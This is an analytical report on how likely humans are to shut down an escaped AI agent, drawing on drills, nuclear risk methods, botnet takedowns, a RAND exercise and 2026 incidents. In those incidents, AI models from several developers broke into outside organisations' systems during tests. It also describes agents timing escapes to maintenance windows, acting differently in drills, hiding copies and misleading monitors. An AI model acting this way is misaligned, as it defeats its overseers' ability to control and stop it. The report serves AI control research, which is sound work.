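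Part of the method is to compare a margin with its uncertainty. If a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy and scientists expect 130, give or take 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty. For a shutdown, the natural margin is time. In Palisade's copying tests, a model needed at least 30 minutes to make each copy. If a team can cut an agent's network connection in 10 minutes, give or take 5, it has a margin of 20 minutes, four times the uncertainty.

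That margin disappears if the team starts late. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how a typical AI company might oversee its own coding agents, using public documents. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how quickly agents act. (As before, a late alarm counts against r, not q.)

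The weapons example shows that people can reasonably trust something they no longer test in full. But the laboratories had a large archive of full tests, and the physics hasn't changed since. No such archive exists for attempts to stop AI agents that have spread around the world, and these agents, unlike warheads, may react to the people inspecting them.

### What people can test now

A shutdown attempt has several parts, and people can test most of them separately at a tolerable cost:

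| Part of the attempt | A practical test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Cancel a test agent's accounts and check whether any still work | Accounts that nobody knows an agent has |
| Powering down a cluster | Cut all power to one spare cluster, including its backup supply | Faults that appear only when many sites shut down together |
| Locating copies | Put harmless copies on rented machines and have a team search for them | Hiding places the testers didn't think of |
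| Reaching the decision-maker | Call without warning at random hours and time the response | Jammed phone lines or faked messages |
| Getting outside firms to act | Ask a cloud provider to suspend a test account | Objections from a paying customer |

The search for copies is probably the most useful of these. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, so it is very important to know whether any copies are elsewhere. If a team found 18 of 20 planted copies, the testers could be 95% confident that it would find at least 72% of similar copies. However, an agent may hide its copies better than the testers did.

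Accidents sometimes serve as unplanned tests. Colgan and colleagues describe two events in which backup power kept data centres running, and both should count as failed tests of cutting off grid electricity to stop an agent.

Reaching the decision-maker is easy to test only if everyone knows who that is. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in the public record as having the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an AI company's internal agents. They found someone named who can temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody named who can reduce it. They point out that companies may have such people without disclosing who they are, but an outside assessor can't measure how long it takes to reach an unidentified person.

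A full trial against a capable agent that spreads and resists shutdown is still too dangerous, and nobody can test a national blackout without causing much of the damage that the cost ceiling is meant to limit.

### Who has run a drill?

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that AI companies have already revoked or restricted access to models in comparatively minor incidents, and that compute providers can suspend the hardware a runaway system needs to spread. The paper recommends regular tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an emergency, so that they remember the procedures. Such simulations could reveal that two people each expect the other to call the cloud provider, but not whether a server will turn off.

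No developer or government appears to have published the results of a drill in which people tried to find and stop an AI system running outside its developer's machines. Some may have run one privately. A company has little reason to publish the results of a failed drill, so any published results would probably be better than typical.

California law may soon require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. An expert panel advising the governor recommended this in November, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This is only a recommendation so far, and a lot depends on what counts as a demonstration, because switching off a model on the developer's own servers is the easiest part.

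The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for companies that fail to maintain a way to shut their systems down. But it doesn't require drills, and the only check it specifically requires comes after the government has issued a shutdown order, so a broken stop command could go unnoticed until then.

### Thirty drills without a failure

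Suppose a developer runs thirty full drills on its own systems and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. When every drill succeeds, dividing three by the number of drills gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure, or nearly 25 years of monthly drills. Even thirty monthly drills would take two and a half years. The developer would probably replace its models several times in that period, so the early drills would be evidence about systems it no longer runs.

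If one of the thirty drills fails, the upper limit rises to about 15%. The developer will presumably fix the cause, which makes the next attempt more likely to work. But the fix makes the earlier results harder to use, because they came from a different procedure.

These limits apply only to emergencies that resemble the drills. If all thirty drills took place on weekday afternoons, with the whole team ready and an agent that complied, they provide little evidence about shutting down a resisting agent on a Sunday night. Unannounced drills at random times would make the timing and the team's readiness more realistic, but they still wouldn't test an agent that resists.

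Planners can treat the success rate in unfamiliar conditions as unknown. Suppose drills support a 0.9 chance of success in familiar emergencies, and planners think 70% of real emergencies would be familiar. If the chance of success in the rest could be anything from zero to one, the overall chance is between 0.63 and 0.93. That is a wide range, and more drills of the same kind would barely narrow it.

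### Putting the parts together

Testing parts separately takes far fewer resources than running full drills, but someone then has to combine the results. If an attempt has five necessary parts that each work with probability 0.9, and their failures are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.59, as with the five sites earlier. If the failures aren't independent, the probability of success could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

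Out of 100 attempts, each part fails in ten. All five might fail in the same ten attempts, perhaps because they depend on the same login system, and the other 90 attempts would succeed. Or each part might fail in a different ten attempts, so that only 50 succeed. In general, for parts with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min pᵢ

The loss is recoverable in either case if θ = 0.5, but if θ = 0.8, whether it is recoverable depends on how the failures are linked. With ten such parts, the chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 0.9.

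Shared failures therefore do less harm here than they do with the two valves on one pipe, where only one valve has to work. An attempt needs all five parts to work, so failures that happen together spoil fewer attempts than failures that happen at different times.

Assessors can avoid some of this uncertainty by estimating the chance of locating every copy, then the chance of cutting the power given that the team has located them all, and so on. Multiplying these figures gives the right answer even if the parts depend on each other. The conditional figures are hard to get, because a separate test of the power controls doesn't show how well they would work after a week-long search that may have alerted the agent.

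### The case against core damage frequency

Nuclear regulators have used this kind of calculation for decades to estimate core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage events per year of running a reactor. US regulators require an estimate before they license a reactor. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that regulators should stop using this metric.

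The standard calculation starts with the rate of initiating events, such as equipment failures or floods, which could damage the reactor's core if its protections failed. It multiplies that rate by the share of those events that do damage the core. Analysts usually set this share equal to the proportion of time the protections are out of order. If a flood comes once every ten years and the backup generators are out of order 1% of the time, the result is one core damage event every thousand years.

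This works if the generators are in the same condition when the flood arrives as they are on an ordinary day. But the flood may wash them away, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011, when, by the paper's count, it destroyed 12 of 13. If one flood in fifty destroys generators that were working, the share rises from 1% to about 3%, and core damage becomes three times as likely. In the mathematics, the error is the long-run average of a covariance:

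true frequency − usual estimate = average of cov(protections down, rate of initiating events)

Wortman and colleagues argue that this missing term can't be negative, because an initiating event never repairs a broken generator, so the usual estimate is either right or too low. They also think nobody can correct the estimate, because a reactor will have at most one core damage event and most have none, which leaves no direct observations from which to estimate the missing term. They would rather regulators set detailed rules than rely on a number with an unknown bias.

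The basic criticism is sound, because tests on ordinary days don't show how well protections work in an emergency, which may itself disable them. But part of the criticism goes too far. Modern earthquake studies do estimate the chance that a quake will break the safety equipment along with everything else. Ordinary tests could also sometimes underestimate the protections. For example, operators sometimes shut a reactor down before a hurricane arrives, which makes the protections strongest when the danger is greatest.

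### An adversary that picks its moment

An AI system could time its actions to when a safeguard is down, whereas a flood is no more likely when the generators are broken. Suppose a developer's stop command is out of service for maintenance 1% of the time. If emergencies came at random, the command would be unavailable in one emergency in a hundred. But an agent that could read the maintenance calendar might start copying itself only during those hours. The command would then be unavailable every time, even though the developer's test records would look the same.

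An agent could also attack the parts it found easiest to break. In the five-part example, if failures are independent and the agent reduces one part's chance of working from 0.9 to 0.3, the chance that a shutdown attempt succeeds falls from 0.59 to 0.20, even though the other four parts work as well as they did in testing.

Drills are also vulnerable to this. An agent that can recognise a drill might stop promptly in every one and behave differently in a real emergency. Thirty successes would then be strong evidence that it obeys in drills, but no evidence that it would obey in an emergency.

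The nuclear methods were not designed for a system that may act against its operators. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, point out that the standard analysis includes only unintentional human failures, such as misreading a dial, and leaves out sabotage. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They think fixed failure rates are of limited use because the system can find new ways to fail and exploit them.

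A developer can reduce the problem by having some of its own engineers play the adversary. It could give them the maintenance calendar, the test schedule and a list of known weaknesses, and let them choose when to start the exercise. The success rate against them would probably be a better estimate of q than the rate in scheduled drills, but it might still be too high for a system that is better than the engineers at finding weaknesses.

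### Estimates as a way to find weaknesses

Estimates of nuclear accident risk have a mixed record. Sornette and colleagues compared typical estimates of how often reactor cores are damaged with what had happened over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The high end of those estimates, one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, implies about one event over that period. There were three to five, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three.

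This could still be bad luck. If the expected number was between 1 and 1.5, the chance of three or more is roughly 8% to 19%. Large releases of radioactive material are harder to attribute to luck. The estimates implied about 0.1 of them, and there were two to four. If the estimates were right, even two would happen only about 1% of the time or less, though the counts are very small and reactors differ a great deal. The standard methods also analyse one reactor at a time, so they are poorly suited to a tsunami that disables several.

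However, Sornette and colleagues defend the analysis as a way to compare safety measures and to give regulators and operators a common basis for discussion. They write that specialists use it mainly for these purposes and have long accepted that it doesn't measure the true risk. Repeating it as new incidents occur has helped plants improve their safety barriers.

Their data suggest a limit to this, too. Across 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, they found that the rate fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, probably because of better safety measures, but the incidents that still happened were just as likely as before to become very costly. The industry had become better at preventing incidents but apparently not at containing them. Shutting down an AI system that has already escaped is containment, so a developer's good record of preventing escapes may be weak evidence about q.

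An invented shutdown plan shows how a rough estimate can still be useful. Each chance is conditional on the earlier parts having worked:

| Part, in order | Chance it works | q if this part always worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the decision-maker | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Locating every copy | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Getting outside firms to act | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Revoking credentials | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Powering down the clusters | 0.97 | 0.47 |

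q is currently 0.46. Perfecting the search would raise it by about 0.31, compared with about 0.01 for perfecting the power controls. If all five figures were 10% lower, q would be 0.27, but the search would still be the best place to spend money.

The ranking is therefore more reliable than the number, as long as the errors are similar for every part. An adversary could make them very different. If an agent secretly held spare accounts, the chance of revoking all its credentials might be 0.3 instead of 0.98, and the part that looked strongest would be the weakest. So the ranking is useful for deciding whether to improve the search or the power controls, but it isn't a reason to stop checking for hidden accounts.

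### Ranges instead of single figures

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI in 2025 with some of these problems in mind. Power engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Under their framework, assessors therefore place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of giving precise probabilities. They must also write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can see what would make the estimate wrong. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

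This suits shutdown estimates fairly well, but the bands would have to be narrower. Powers of ten are useful for comparing a one-in-a-thousand risk with a one-in-a-million risk, but a single band covering failure probabilities from 10% to 100% would include both a system with a q of 0.85 and one with a q of 0.05.

Carrying the ranges through the calculation also shows how little separate tests can establish about q. If each of five parts works with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, q is between 0.33 and 0.77 if the failures are independent. If nothing is known about how the failures are linked, q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. An assessor who reported only a single figure of 0.5 would hide how wide these ranges are.

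Carlucci and colleagues are more pessimistic about numerical estimates. Analysts have estimated the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by dividing an attack into steps and giving each a probability. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of this method fails for loss of control, because there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature way to measure how inclined a model is to misbehave. Fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failure of particular parts, may also miss dangers that arise when every part works as intended. For example, a monitor and a stop command could both pass their tests, but the delay between them could still give an agent time to escape.

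These are strong objections to forecasting whether people will lose control of an AI system, but they apply less to q. People plan a shutdown attempt, so its steps are easier to list, and several of them can be tested in ordinary ways. The lack of a good measure of how models are inclined to behave is still a problem, because q depends on how the system would react.

The written assumptions may be the most useful part of such an assessment. One might be that an agent has only the twelve accounts on the developer's list. If the agent later gains permission to open its own accounts, the old estimate of q no longer applies, and the developer should repeat the credential test before relying on an estimate of q again.

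## What do real takedowns and crisis exercises show?

Police, companies and governments have often tried to stop software running on other people's machines. The most useful cases are attempts to take down botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. Like an escaped AI system, a botnet can have copies in many countries, and somebody usually wants to keep it running.

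### Four botnets

The Conficker worm began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Each infected machine checked for instructions at web addresses calculated from the date. Researchers calculated the same addresses in advance, and a coalition called the Conficker Working Group arranged to register or block them first. In March 2009, the worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250.

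The coalition had little power to compel anyone. It included ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, but SecurityWeek reports that the registries for national domains generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and that local laws sometimes made blocking difficult. ICANN's review (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

| Botnet | Who acted, and under what authority | Time taken | What they disabled | Did it return? |
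|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Security firms, domain registries and ICANN, mostly by voluntary agreement | Nearly a year | The author's control, but not the worm itself | It never went away |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | The FBI, foreign police and security firms, with US court orders | A weekend, after months of preparation | The operators' control of nearly all infected machines | A new version appeared within about six weeks |
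| TrickBot, 2020 | Microsoft and partners, with a US court order; separately, the US military | About a week | 94% of the known servers | Yes, within months |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police in eight countries, using national police powers | About a week, after more than two years of investigation | The main servers, and later the malware itself | Yes, after about ten months |

The US Department of Homeland Security funded a review of the first case, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the coalition's biggest success was preventing the author from taking control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports that millions of machines still had the worm in January 2011. Nearly a million still had it six years after the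 coalition cut off its author, even though the attackers had basically abandoned it.

GameOver Zeus was harder to cut off because infected machines passed instructions to one another. In January 2013, researchers took over almost the whole network but missed a second layer of control, which the operators used to win it back within two weeks. The 2014 operation dealt with both layers. About six weeks later, the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the infected machines were out of the criminals' control, but the number of infections had fallen by only 31%.

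During its takedown of TrickBot, Microsoft initially found 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those. TrickBot survived anyway, and in November 2021 criminals used machines infected with it to reinstall Emotet, which police had deleted from infected computers in April. Emotet's return shows why it matters whether anyone else can restart a system after a successful shutdown.

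None of the four takedowns clearly meets the success condition suggested earlier, that every copy stops and none restarts within a year. If the period were six months from the deletion of the malware, Emotet would pass. If taking control away from the operators were enough, Conficker and GameOver Zeus would pass too.

That last condition would be much too weak for an AI agent. A machine infected with Conficker did little without new instructions, so cutting it off from the malware's author made it fairly harmless. But a copy of an AI agent can decide for itself what to do next. Taking over a server that sends it messages might stop copies from coordinating, but each could keep working.

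### Cutting off a country

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran's government ordered internet providers to disconnect the country from the rest of the world. The disconnection took about a day. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 5% of normal. The government began restoring access after several days.

The government deliberately left some of that remaining 5% connected to keep certain institutions online. But this was close to the best case for an internet shutdown, because the government had power over the providers, had spent years building a domestic network that could run separately, and was willing to accept large economic losses.

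A small leak could be enough for an AI system to escape. A single 100-megabit connection, which many homes have, could carry a terabyte of model weights out of the country in about 22 hours, which is less time than the disconnection took.

### When AI models entered real systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases show how quickly the developers noticed the problem and what happened when they intervened.

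OpenAI's engineers had several chances to intervene before its agents reached Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that led responders to one of its cybersecurity tests. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, responders took the affected software offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by just after midnight on 8 July the agents were back on the internet through another route.

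The July repair was meant to contain the agents, not shut them down, because OpenAI wanted the tests to continue. Its failure shows that closing the route an agent has used is much less reliable than stopping the agent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the repair hadn't understood the significance of what colleagues had noticed in May.

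Hugging Face had already removed the agents from its own systems when it announced the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data was affected. Another alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which connected the two companies' cases on 20 July, partly because both had found the same stolen credentials.

The first alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By the next day, they had blocked new runs of the test. But OpenAI didn't report that it had shut down all work involving that family of models until 23 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

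Stopping the tests was fairly easy once somebody decided to do it, but stopping every version took ten days, even though the company was searching its own machines. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the model responsible for most of the original intrusion would not have prevented this.

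Anthropic took longer to find its cases, the earliest of which dated from April. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

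The search had missed some records. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
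| OpenAI | July | An alert on 19 July | Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems, and OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | A search of its records on 23–24 July | The runs finished; in one, the model stopped its attack |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | A further search in August | The run finished |
| Google, three incidents | May | A notice to developers in late July | The model stopped itself |

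The information about Google comes from Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular, the outside company running the tests, said it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September. Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating.

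Relying on models to stop themselves would be risky. One Anthropic model abandoned its attack after concluding that its target was real, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. In the January incident, the model could not abort its task, so a simple way for models to give up might have helped.

These incidents give little evidence that the models could have defeated a shutdown attempt. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases, and both Anthropic and OpenAI could stop the tests themselves. The main difficulty was noticing that something was wrong, which counts against r rather than q.

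### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Governments would probably have to make decisions with less information than these companies had. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour discussion, participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on an imaginary crisis.

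Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied a lot between groups. The third had one official and 11 analysts, while all 11 people in the fourth were current or former officials.

The organisers first told the players that a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and weren't communicating with anyone.

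In the first half, the players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- **China:** they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI agent:** they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

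The players thought they could not both prepare for a confrontation with China and work closely with it. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A wrong guess in the first week, possibly before anyone knows there is an AI system to stop, could make a later shutdown harder. Suppose the United States has a 20% chance of stopping the agents alone and a 60% chance with China's help. If confronting China has a 50% chance of ruling out cooperation, doing so lowers the United States' chance of success from 60% to 40%.

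Once they knew about the agents, all four groups wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but had no list of what to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks the group would need to organise a response.

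Players also disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that the agents could use. Some thought this might help, but others worried that people would wreck equipment needed for the response. Including such destruction among the permitted means would be unusual, and the harm it would cause would be very hard to estimate.

Many players thought current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue agent might be "nearly impossible" because it had already spread so far. This is a serious warning about preparation, but it does not measure q. The exercise tested what people would recommend. The organisers had written the second half in advance and did not work out whether isolating a data centre in the first week would have stopped the agents.

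### What experts have estimated

Surveys of AI researchers don't estimate q either. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers what probability they put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%.

The question doesn't specify which humans would try to control the systems, what they could do, or how long they would have. It also combines the chance that people lose control with the chance that they fail to regain it. Suppose every failed shutdown leads to catastrophe. Someone could answer 10% because they think a dangerous system has a 10% chance of escaping and nobody could stop it (q = 0). Someone else could give the same answer because they think escape has a 50% chance and a shutdown would work 80% of the time (q = 0.8).

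A better question would describe a particular attempt. For example:

*An AI agent has copies on 1,000 rented servers in ten countries. The US and Chinese governments learn that they must stop it, but not where the copies are. They may cut power to any data centre but may not black out a city. What is the chance that they stop every copy within 30 days and that none restarts without their permission in the following year?*

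Forecasters might still disagree widely, but they would be answering the same question. Asking them about an agent on ten servers and then on 100,000 would also show how much of their pessimism depends on how far the agent has spread.

### Which way the evidence is biased

Past attempts probably make stopping a capable, escaped AI system look easier than it would be. One reason is that people usually attempt a takedown when they expect it to work. Suppose that of 100 botnets, 50 are easy targets with a 0.8 chance of being stopped and 50 are hard targets with a 0.2 chance. If investigators go after 40 easy ones and 10 hard ones, they will succeed about 68% of the time. Using that record to estimate q for a hard target would give a figure more than three times too high.

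There is also some selection in the other direction, because the four botnets here became famous for being large and persistent. They were probably harder to stop than most. Hardly anyone hears about a small botnet that a hosting company shuts down after one email. Even without these problems, four cases are too few for a useful success rate.

Another reason to expect takedowns to be less successful against AI agents is that botnet software doesn't plan and relies on its operators to do so. TrickBot's operators, for example, added servers during the takedown. But a few criminals can make only a limited number of decisions in a day, and police can arrest them. If every copy of an agent can look for new machines and respond to investigators, arresting its operator may achieve very little.

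However, botnets can run on almost any home computer, while the most capable AI models need specialised chips. Botnets are therefore too pessimistic a comparison for large models, though less so for small models that can run on ordinary devices.

The people fighting botnets were also limited mostly to redirecting traffic, seizing servers and asking other organisations for help, and they had good reason not to damage innocent owners' computers. A government facing a deadly AI system might cut the power to whole data centres. For an attempt with a much higher cost ceiling, q is therefore probably higher than botnet takedowns suggest, as long as investigators can find the copies.

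In the 2026 test incidents, the developers could stop the tests directly and had detailed records of what the models had done. An attempt to stop a system on unknown machines, without such records, would probably go worse. The known incidents also probably overestimate how often people notice in time, because they exclude any agent that hid its activity well enough to avoid detection.

Better monitoring may help, but a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its new safeguards on the earlier incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that review models' reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case because that reasoning led them to treat the model's targets as simulated.

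The direction of bias in the RAND exercise is less clear. Players in a game may recommend an electromagnetic pulse more readily than they would if real hospitals might lose power, which would make r look too high. But these players had only two hours, no preparation, and no staff to check which options would work, which could make q look too low. The scenario was also severe, with agents already spread around the world, so the players' pessimism is weak evidence about an agent that has reached only a few servers.

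All this evidence is also getting old. AI models are far more capable now than they were during the 2025 exercise, and botnets from 2009 or 2014 resemble current systems even less. Uuk and colleagues warn that studies of AI capabilities may consistently lag behind the newest models. If newer systems are better at copying themselves and avoiding detection, older results will make q look too high.

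The people trying to stop them have better tools as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An investigator who hadn't arranged access to a suitable model beforehand might lose valuable time, so q can depend on ordinary preparations such as choosing which AI model to use.
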